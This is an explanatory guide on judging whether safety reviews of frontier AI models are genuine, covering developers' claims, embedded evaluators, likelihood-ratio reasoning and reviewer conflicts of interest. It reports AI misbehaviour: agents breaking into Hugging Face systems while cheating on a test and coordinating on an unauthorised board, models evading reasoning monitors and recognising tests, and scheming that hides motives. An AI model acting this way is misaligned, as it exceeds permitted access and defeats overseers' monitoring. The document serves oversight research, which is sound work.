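# How to judge whether a safety review of a frontier AI model is genuine

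## What a safety review of a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish claims about the models' safety. They may claim, for example, that a model gives little real help to someone building a biological weapon, or that the company's monitors would notice if the model misbehaved. A safety review is any examination of such a claim. Some reviewers test the model themselves, others check the developer's evidence for gaps, and since the summer of 2026 a few have worked inside a developer's offices.

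People in the field often use the terms "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. An evaluation measures or characterises a system or a company, verification establishes whether a specific claim is true, and an assessment may do either or both. The paper reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work based on deep access to non-public information, which it says nobody was yet doing in full at the end of 2025. The word "review" covers all of these.

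### The claims and where to find them

A developer's claims usually appear in three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a standing policy in which the developer names the dangers it will measure, sets thresholds, and commits to safeguards once a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes two stages of internal work under such a policy. Staff first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

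With each major release, the developer also publishes a system card that gives the model's test results and lists its safeguards. OpenAI ties its cards to its Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are "High" and "Critical". The card for o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, was the first that OpenAI issued under version 2 of the framework. Anyone comparing cards therefore has to check which version applied.

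In a recent card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also conceded that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A developer has little to gain by inventing admissions like these, so they deserve more trust than the assurances around them.

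In a risk report, the developer uses its evidence to argue how large a particular danger is. Anthropic has written one on sabotage by its own models. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each step.

All three documents rest on samples of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company uses proxies, such as fixed sets of tasks that check whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial or hides an obstacle from its user. Results also depend on the test settings. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the model's lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are defensible, but the safety scores then describe the model only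 at its lowest reasoning setting and don't support claims about the model in general.

### How a review proceeds

An outside review begins with a contract that sets which question the reviewer will examine, on which version of the model, and for how long. The reviewer also signs a non-disclosure agreement. The public seldom sees these terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreement, which treats its own terms as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

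By default OpenAI gives testers the models it intends to make public, and it gives them more access where it thinks the question requires it. For GPT-5 it supplied early checkpoints (versions saved before training ended), and it gave testers in biology and cybersecurity the model both with and without its safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

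A reviewer does not have to test the model. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, the worry was that a malicious user could retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI estimated the worst case by retraining the model this way itself. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors and collected their recommendations. It changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review and notes that a reviewer who only reads about a test can find a flaw in its design but will miss errors that appear only when somebody runs it.

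The reviewer sends the draft to the developer before publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors write about unreleased models, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required approval of the text. The system card then usually includes a summary, and some reviewers publish a fuller report on their own sites. Meanwhile the developer decides whether to release the model, fix something first or wait, and the reviewer has no vote in that decision.

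### Who does the reviewing

AI companies do most safety reviews themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all run their own testing programmes before and after release. Internal teams know the system best and can test it throughout training, and a board or one of its committees can read material that outsiders may not see. But internal teams are not independent, because their employer wants to ship the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

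A rival developer can review a model with comparable skill and no wish to flatter its maker. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they looked for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to support human misuse, and capabilities that could undermine tests and oversight. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

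Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models respected the ranking of instructions well but were less good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). The Claude models did especially well or especially badly on scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, depending on the test. Each company therefore published unflattering results about the other. But the models were already on the market, GPT-5 was not available during the testing, and the exercise could not have stopped a release. A rival also has its own reasons to be harsh, or to be gentle if it expects the same in return.

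Third-party bodies, such as METR, are organisations that the developer neither owns nor governs. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. These bodies can choose their own methods and put their own reputations behind the results, but they cannot compel a developer to show them anything. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as any customer, while a select few had early or privileged access that depended on the developer's goodwill. A reviewer doesn't need that goodwill if the model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels the June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and the evaluations of OpenAI's models "Partnership". A review without the developer's involvement keeps the reviewer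 independent, but it comes after release and covers only what the public can access.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sell no products and do not depend on developers' fees. Their tests before release have found problems that developers then fixed. But they too rely on the developer for access and time, and they answer to governments with interests of their own. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had repaired a weakness in the safeguards and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked in the released version.

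### Genuine and shielding reviews

A problem with all outside review of unreleased models is that the developer usually chooses the reviewer, grants the access and influences the report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no law that requires third-party evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the reviewing team and picks the staff the team may question.

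Developers have reasons for some of this control. A report on how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker, and companies worry that visiting evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny, accept that many details should stay confidential. Developer control is therefore only weak evidence that a review isn't genuine. It matters more whether the reviewer could still reach and publish a bad verdict.

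A review is *genuine* if its published verdict would probably have been different had the claim been false, and *shielding* if the verdict would probably have been favourable either way.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors would detect an AI agent that tried to switch them off. One reviewer receives the monitoring code and an agent to attack the monitors with, has three weeks, and may publish the number of successful attacks. Another receives a slide presentation and a selection of logs. Both write that they found no serious problem. If the monitors were broken, the first reviewer would probably have noticed and reported it, but the second would still have written that they found no serious problem.

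Both reviewers in this example are honest. The terms describe how somebody set up a review and don't accuse the people who did the work. A careful evaluator who states every limit can still serve as a shield if the developer tells the public only that independent experts examined the model. For example, the UK institute reported openly that it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and anyone who mentioned its testing but left that out would have made sound work falsely reassuring. A late checkpoint and a fixed launch date are enough to produce a shielding review, even if nobody plans to deceive.

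Both terms are also matters of degree. Reviewers miss things even under good conditions, and a weak review sometimes catches a false claim by luck. A favourable report is good evidence that monitors work if the reviewer would miss broken ones one time in ten, but almost no evidence if the reviewer would miss them nine times in ten. Most real reviews fall somewhere between. A team with good access to the model but none to the company's internal procedures may, in the same report, give a genuine review of what the model can do and a shielding review of how the company monitors it.

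### From short tests to embedded evaluators

OpenAI says it has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. By 2025 the practice had become routine, at least at a few companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. But Brundage and colleagues say that testers usually get a few weeks at most, and often only days, and that most access is limited to sending the model prompts and reading its replies.

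In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release, that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

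An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to non-public material. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but always had an escort on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The summary still contained unfavourable findings about OpenAI's monitoring, which is decent evidence that the review could have exposed a false claim.

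In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access that Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's.

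## Stating the claim and what a favourable verdict would prove

The terms of these pilots matter more for some claims than for others. Six weeks of restricted access may be enough to judge whether a developer's test suite has obvious gaps, but far too little to judge whether the developer behaves as it says it does. So before asking who paid for a review or what the reviewer could see, a reader should write down the exact claim, the model version, the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold, and a result that would refute it.

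### From a vague claim to a refutable one

"Externally tested for safety" is a typical vague claim. It is true if anyone outside the company runs any test, even if the model fails. A review can't support the claim, because no finding could refute it.

Comparisons sound more exact but often have the same weakness. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the journalist Caroline Ryan quotes a post in which Anthropic explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". A reader can check that claim, because there must be a particular set of tests and scores for both models. But it is a much narrower claim, about the model's performance on those tests rather than its safety.

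The developer in the earlier example, who claims that its monitors would detect an agent that tried to switch them off, could make the claim refutable by writing, "In internal coding work in October, the monitors on this version of the model flag at least 95 of every 100 attempts to switch them off, even if the attacker has read the monitoring code." A reviewer could then make 200 attempts. If the monitors only just meet the claim, they should miss about ten, and missing twelve or thirteen would be ordinary bad luck. Missing thirty would refute the claim. The developer could not then reply that the reviewer had tested an older model, or that no real attacker would know the code, because it had committed itself on both points beforehand.

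Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a post of 30 September 2026, proposes a design for outside review in which developers state their safety claims, evaluators try to verify or falsify them, and the public gets a report. The Frontier Model Forum describes the evaluators' job a little differently, as helping to "identify issues or validate critical safety claims". That wording allows reviewers to report problems, but a reviewer whom a company hires to validate a claim is expected to confirm it. If the brief includes trying to falsify the claim, the two sides have a reason to agree in advance on what would count as failure. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and limits them to the danger that models covertly subvert their developers. It also warns that embedded reviews "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings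 have little influence on decisions.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about such subversion, and Apollo is now examining four very similar claims at OpenAI. One is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment, meaning use inside the company. A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim, but to confirm it the reviewer would have to know what every agent did in every session. If 50 sessions out of a very large number contained an attempt, a reviewer who read a random 1% of all sessions and recognised every attempt in them would have about a 40% chance of finding even one. A finding of no attempts therefore means little unless the reviewer also reports how much of the record they searched.

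A reviewer can confirm a refutable claim and still learn little about safety. Anthropic's example, in Ryan's account, concerns conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every question on the subject would score perfectly on a test of refusals but fail any user who needed help, so confirming a claim of "99% refusals" would not establish whether the model is safe. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions that lead from a test result to a conclusion about safety. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

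Claim-based review also lets the developer choose what gets reviewed. If a company makes no claim about a danger, the reviewer has nothing to falsify. To address this, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify claims and also evaluate the company's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Readers can do a rough version of this by listing the dangers in the developer's safety framework and checking which ones the review left out.

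### Testing the wrong thing

A scope error occurs when a reviewer examines one thing and someone draws a conclusion about another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where people judge the risk from a whole system or organisation by only one part of it, such as a component that a reviewer tested alone.

This is a general problem in testing AI. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that results at one level don't necessarily carry over to the next. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers who used AI tools unexpectedly took longer to finish their tasks. The tools in that trial are now old, but a test of the tools alone could not have shown their effect on the people using them. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative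 about a model outside the test's specific settings.

Some claims are mainly about the company, not the model. A developer may say that its monitors cover every internal use, or that it never deploys a model above a certain threshold without safeguards. Prompting the model would not reveal that one team had switched its monitors off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that embedded assessors cover at least the model's alignment and two things outside the model: the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions on those agents.

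*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks reviews by four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level. A favourable verdict at that level may be sound about the system and still give no support to a claim about the company.

A reviewer who wants to test a claim about the company needs different material. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an outside party assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper acknowledges drawbacks, including risks to information security, extra cost and damage to the company's reputation. The risk to reputation is hard to avoid, because any review that could expose a false claim could also embarrass the company. According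 to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If that is right, even four favourable reports would not show whether it does.

A correct verdict can also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists changes after release that call for new tests. Some are made by the developer, such as linking the model to web search, fine-tuning it for a special field or lengthening its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), while others come from outside, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Few readers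 will find such conditions in a system card, but they can compare the version and date in the review with those of the product they are using.

The table matches some claims with the material a reviewer would need. The wording of the claims is illustrative, except for the second, which follows an example from Apollo.

| Claim | What the reviewer must examine | A result that would refute the claim |
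|---|---|---|
| The released model gives no useful help with a biological attack | The released version, with its safeguards on | One method that reliably obtains such help |
| No intermediate checkpoint gamed its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal | Checkpoints from throughout the run, with their reasoning | One checkpoint that did |
| Training did not reward deception | Training data, tasks and reward signals | A set of tasks on which deceptive answers regularly earned more reward |
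| Agents inside the company never tried to disable oversight | Records of internal use | One confirmed attempt |
| The company follows its safety framework | Decision records and interviews with staff | A model that crossed a threshold without the promised safeguards |

### Final checkpoints and the Hugging Face incident

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. That timing is reasonable for assessing what the public will be able to do with the model, but bad for finding out what the model did during its development.

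The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated it over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it, and the argument rests largely on timing. A reviewer who receives a model just before launch cannot prevent something its agents did months earlier, however good the tests are. Tests of an older, released model might have revealed a general tendency to cheat, but that would have been a warning about a different model.

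Outside testers might have found the same behaviour in the final checkpoint, but only after the break-in. In Apollo's other examples, a misaligned model might start running inside the company without authorisation or try to corrupt the training of its successor. In both cases, harm could also come before there is anything to release, so a claim that a developer can safely use a model internally needs a review before that use begins and for as long as it continues.

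Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a late test will miss scheming if two conditions both hold, but that if either fails, testers can find robust evidence of it in the final checkpoint. The first condition is that the model is good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing blatant while its developers have effective oversight. The second is that the developers understand its reasoning too poorly to form good hypotheses about how it would act in other circumstances.

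Training can make both conditions more likely. A tendency may be plain in the reasoning of an intermediate checkpoint and then disappear from view before the run ends. Apollo describes one way this could happen without bad intent. Staff notice alarming reasoning and add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning, then do the same when another problem appears. Each repair can be sensible, but after enough rounds the process is hard to distinguish from training directly against the model's visible reasoning, which may teach the model to hide a motive without removing it. A reviewer would then see a clean final checkpoint whether the repairs had fixed the problem or only concealed it.

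Apollo's remedy is to examine the training run as well. An evaluator could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, or read a log of what the developer noticed during the run and how it responded. Each provides different evidence. For example, tests on a checkpoint can show that the model games an artificial exercise, but only the training data can show whether it did so in real training and was rewarded for it.

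This proposal warrants caution. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, and although it thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, it says it is very uncertain about this. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside controlled tests, so it isn't clear how to look for one even with perfect access. Examining the training run won't help either if a schemer is undetectable throughout. Still, these doubts don't make a clean result from the final checkpoint more informative. That result is weak evidence against competent scheming, but considerably stronger evidence against clumsy misbehaviour.

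### How far a favourable verdict should move a reader

The distinction between genuine and shielding reviews has a simple mathematical form. Write P(favourable | claim true) for the probability that the review ends favourably if the claim is true, and P(favourable | claim false) for the same probability if the claim is false. The strength of a favourable verdict as evidence is the likelihood ratio:

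likelihood ratio = P(favourable | claim true) / P(favourable | claim false)

To update on a favourable verdict, the reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio. The higher the ratio, the more the verdict should raise the reader's confidence. A ratio of 1 should leave that confidence unchanged, because the verdict was equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any real review. Suppose a reader starts out 70% confident in a claim, and a true claim would receive a favourable verdict 95% of the time and a false alarm the other 5%. Of 1,000 such claims, 700 would be true and 300 false.

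A weak review passes 95% of true claims but also 85% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.12. Out of 700 true claims and 300 false ones, it passes 665 true and 255 false. About 72% of the 920 claims that pass are therefore true, so a favourable verdict raises the reader's confidence by about two percentage points, from 70%.

In a stronger review, a false claim passes only 20% of the time, which makes the ratio 4.75. The same 665 true claims pass, along with 60 false ones, so the reader's confidence rises to 665/725, or about 0.92.

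An unfavourable verdict from the weak review can give serious cause for worry, even though a favourable one offers little reassurance. The weak review fails 35 true claims and 45 false ones, so an unfavourable verdict lowers the reader's confidence from 0.70 to about 0.44, compared with about 0.13 for the stronger review. This is one reason to read even a weak review for its criticisms.

The starting probability of 0.70 is the reader's own judgment, and people will disagree about it. Someone who distrusts the developer and starts at 0.30 would end at about 0.32 after a favourable verdict from the weak review and at about 0.67 after one from the stronger review. The two readers can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and it is a better subject for argument than the developer's honesty because it depends on how the review worked, not on what they think of the company.

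Readers usually find P(favourable | claim true) easier to estimate than P(favourable | claim false), because most competent reviewers will pass a sound system. To estimate the second, they have to imagine that the claim is false and work out how the review would have gone. If the reviewer examined the wrong thing, the review could not have detected the failure, so the two probabilities are about equal and confidence stays at 0.70 no matter how rigorous the tests were. If the claim concerns the model's intentions, the model itself may also affect the result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards. That makes a false claim more likely to pass.

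Rough guesses are good enough. A reader who can only say that a false claim would pass between half and four-fifths of the time can still work out that, after a favourable verdict, their confidence in the claim should be between about 0.73 and 0.82. If a developer presents the same verdict as near-proof, the reader can ask which of the two probabilities the developer disputes, and on what evidence.

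### When a bad finding doesn't reach the public

The calculation so far assumes that the published verdict matches the reviewer's, but it may not. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing a contract the agency saw, that some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Information that a company regards as a trade secret can be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

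Let d be the probability that the reviewer finds a real failure, and q the probability that such a finding then reaches the public. A false claim fails in public only if both happen, which has probability dq. If the public is left with a favourable impression in every other case, the false claim passes with probability 1 − dq.

A good reviewer might find 80% of real failures (d = 0.8). If every finding is made public (q = 1), a false claim passes 20% of the time, as in the stronger review above. If only one finding in four is made public (q = 0.25), a false claim passes 80% of the time, and the review loses most of its value to the public even though the reviewer did the same work with the same skill. The table adds two other reviewers for comparison, using the same starting confidence of 0.70 and 95% pass rate for true claims. These inputs are also illustrative.

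| Finds a real failure (d) | Finding reaches the public (q) | False claim passes (1 − dq) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

In the last two rows, a perfect reviewer whose findings become public a quarter of the time gives the public less assurance than one who misses most failures but publishes everything. Better tests and deeper access can't raise d above 1, so when q is 0.25, a false claim will pass at least 75% of the time.

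The formula uses a single q for all findings, but a company may fight harder over a serious finding than over a minor one. In that case, q is lower than average for the failures that matter most. On the other hand, staff are most likely to leak the serious findings. The formula also ignores that the filter would suppress some false alarms, but allowing for that only changes the 0.73 in the second row to 0.74.

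The most important assumption is that a suppressed finding leaves a favourable impression. It fails if the reviewer can tell the public that something important is missing. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A reader who sees such a notice no longer has a favourable verdict to update on, even without knowing what the company removed. So for this purpose, q should count clear warnings of a gap as well as published findings. A right to give such warnings can raise q considerably, even where the developer controls the details.

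## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Who hires the reviewer affects how likely the review is to find a failure and how likely the public is to hear about it. Without anyone lying, a developer can choose a less thorough reviewer, who is less likely to find a failure, and a reviewer who hopes for another contract may soften a finding or leave it out.

### How an honest review becomes lenient

A reviewer makes many small decisions, such as whether a borderline result counts as a failure, whether to spend the last two days on one more attack, and whether a problem belongs in the summary or deep in the report. Each choice may be defensible, but a reviewer who wants repeat business has a reason to make them all in the developer's favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business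 going to dry up?" OpenAI's assurance that no payment depends on the result doesn't cover who gets the next contract.

A developer can also get a lenient verdict by shopping among honest reviewers. Suppose three reviewers would each miss a certain failure 40% of the time, independently, and would each pass a true claim 95% of the time. If the developer hires one at random and the verdict is favourable, a reader who began 70% confident in the claim should end at about 85%. Now suppose the developer gets preliminary results from all three and publishes only a favourable one. The chance that at least one misses the failure is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, and a true claim almost always passes, so the reader should end at only about 75%. The published report looks the same in both cases, so a reader can rule out shopping only by learning whom else the developer approached.

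A reviewer has more to lose from a harsh review if it also does other business with the developer. The classic example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. A harsh audit would have put both the consulting fees and the audit fee at risk. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed in the early 2000s.

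Koivula and Tlaie also worry that a reviewer may own shares in the company under review or hope to work there later. Some of the people best able to assess AI systems come from the developers, and former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. It is hard to say how much these ties matter in practice, since former employees also know better than most where to look for problems.

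### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Enron is a single case, and its auditor might have failed for other reasons. The best causal evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers placed 233 under a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

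J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, compares the two systems in its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. 3ie also describes the bonus.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit |
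| Checks on accuracy | None | Independent agencies back-checked 20% at random |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the first reviewer reported truthfully. The researchers also did back-checks at all the plants a year after the change, so they could compare the auditors' figures with a second reading under both systems. The experiment is useful because outsiders can rarely observe how truthful auditors are.

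Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a passing report. In January 2015, Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks.

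The new system changed several things at once, so comparing the two groups can't show how much a central fund would have achieved alone. An auditor with no client to please might do less work if nobody checked the results.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks and pays its reviewer creates the same conflict, because it wants a favourable report. Thresholds create a similar temptation, since a reviewer who wanted to please the developer could place a borderline model just below OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level. The Gujarat result on emissions gives some reason to hope that better reviews would change what developers do as well as what they publish.

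But the size of the effect in Gujarat is not a reliable guide to its size in AI evaluation. The old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, and auditors put false numbers in their reports. AI evaluators publish under their own names for other experts to read, and any bias is more likely to appear in their choice of questions and wording than in false numbers. Nobody has measured how large that bias is.

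Back-checks are also harder in AI than in pollution audits, where a second team can sample the same chimney. Two careful teams may disagree about whether a model would covertly work against its developer even though neither has misreported anything, so their disagreement would be little evidence of which team was biased. Tests of what a model can do are easier to repeat, provided the second team gets the same version and settings.

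Random assignment requires a supply of reviewers and someone with the authority to assign them. Gujarat had a regulator and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a few developers and not many qualified reviewers. METR, one of the best known reviewers, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Where review is voluntary, a developer can also turn down a reviewer it doesn't like.

AI evaluators often depend more on access to models than on fees, which may be their biggest difference from other reviewers. A developer can end an unpaid relationship as easily as a paid one, so removing fees removes only part of the pressure on the evaluator.

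### Accenture, METR and Goodfire

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead the work of Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, and Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's part.

Accenture, Faculty's parent company, was already in business with Anthropic. The two run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* reported that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training under the partnership. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user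 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in Anthropic's announcement that the partnership would help clients use AI as "a catalyst for reinvention across the enterprise". Accenture therefore gains when businesses trust Claude, and it would be hurt if Faculty found Claude unsafe for the work that Accenture's clients want done.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they say that frontier developers should, at a minimum, not own or govern the evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. The letter came from the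 AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The rule is sensible, even though evaluators that want embedded work would gain from one that excludes a large consulting firm.

Anthropic says it is paying directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help evaluate models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will work with other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans different funding arrangements for different evaluators. Faculty also has experience working with OpenAI,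 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Pulse 2.0's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Specialist Faculty*.

These are reasonable points about competence and fees. Several evaluators with different funders would be harder to influence than one, and more customers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic. But the joint business would give Accenture a reason to be lenient even if a government paid for the evaluation.

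METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and CNBC reports that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It has enough money from donors to annoy a developer without putting its finances at risk. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though donors may pay out the new commitments over several years.

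METR could do without a developer's money more easily than it could do without access. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported a deal in which Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access". A developer can also influence the text of an unpaid review. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but disclosed that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

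Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule covers money from AI companies and their executives, but an investor in Anthropic may be neither, so the rule doesn't fully address this criticism.

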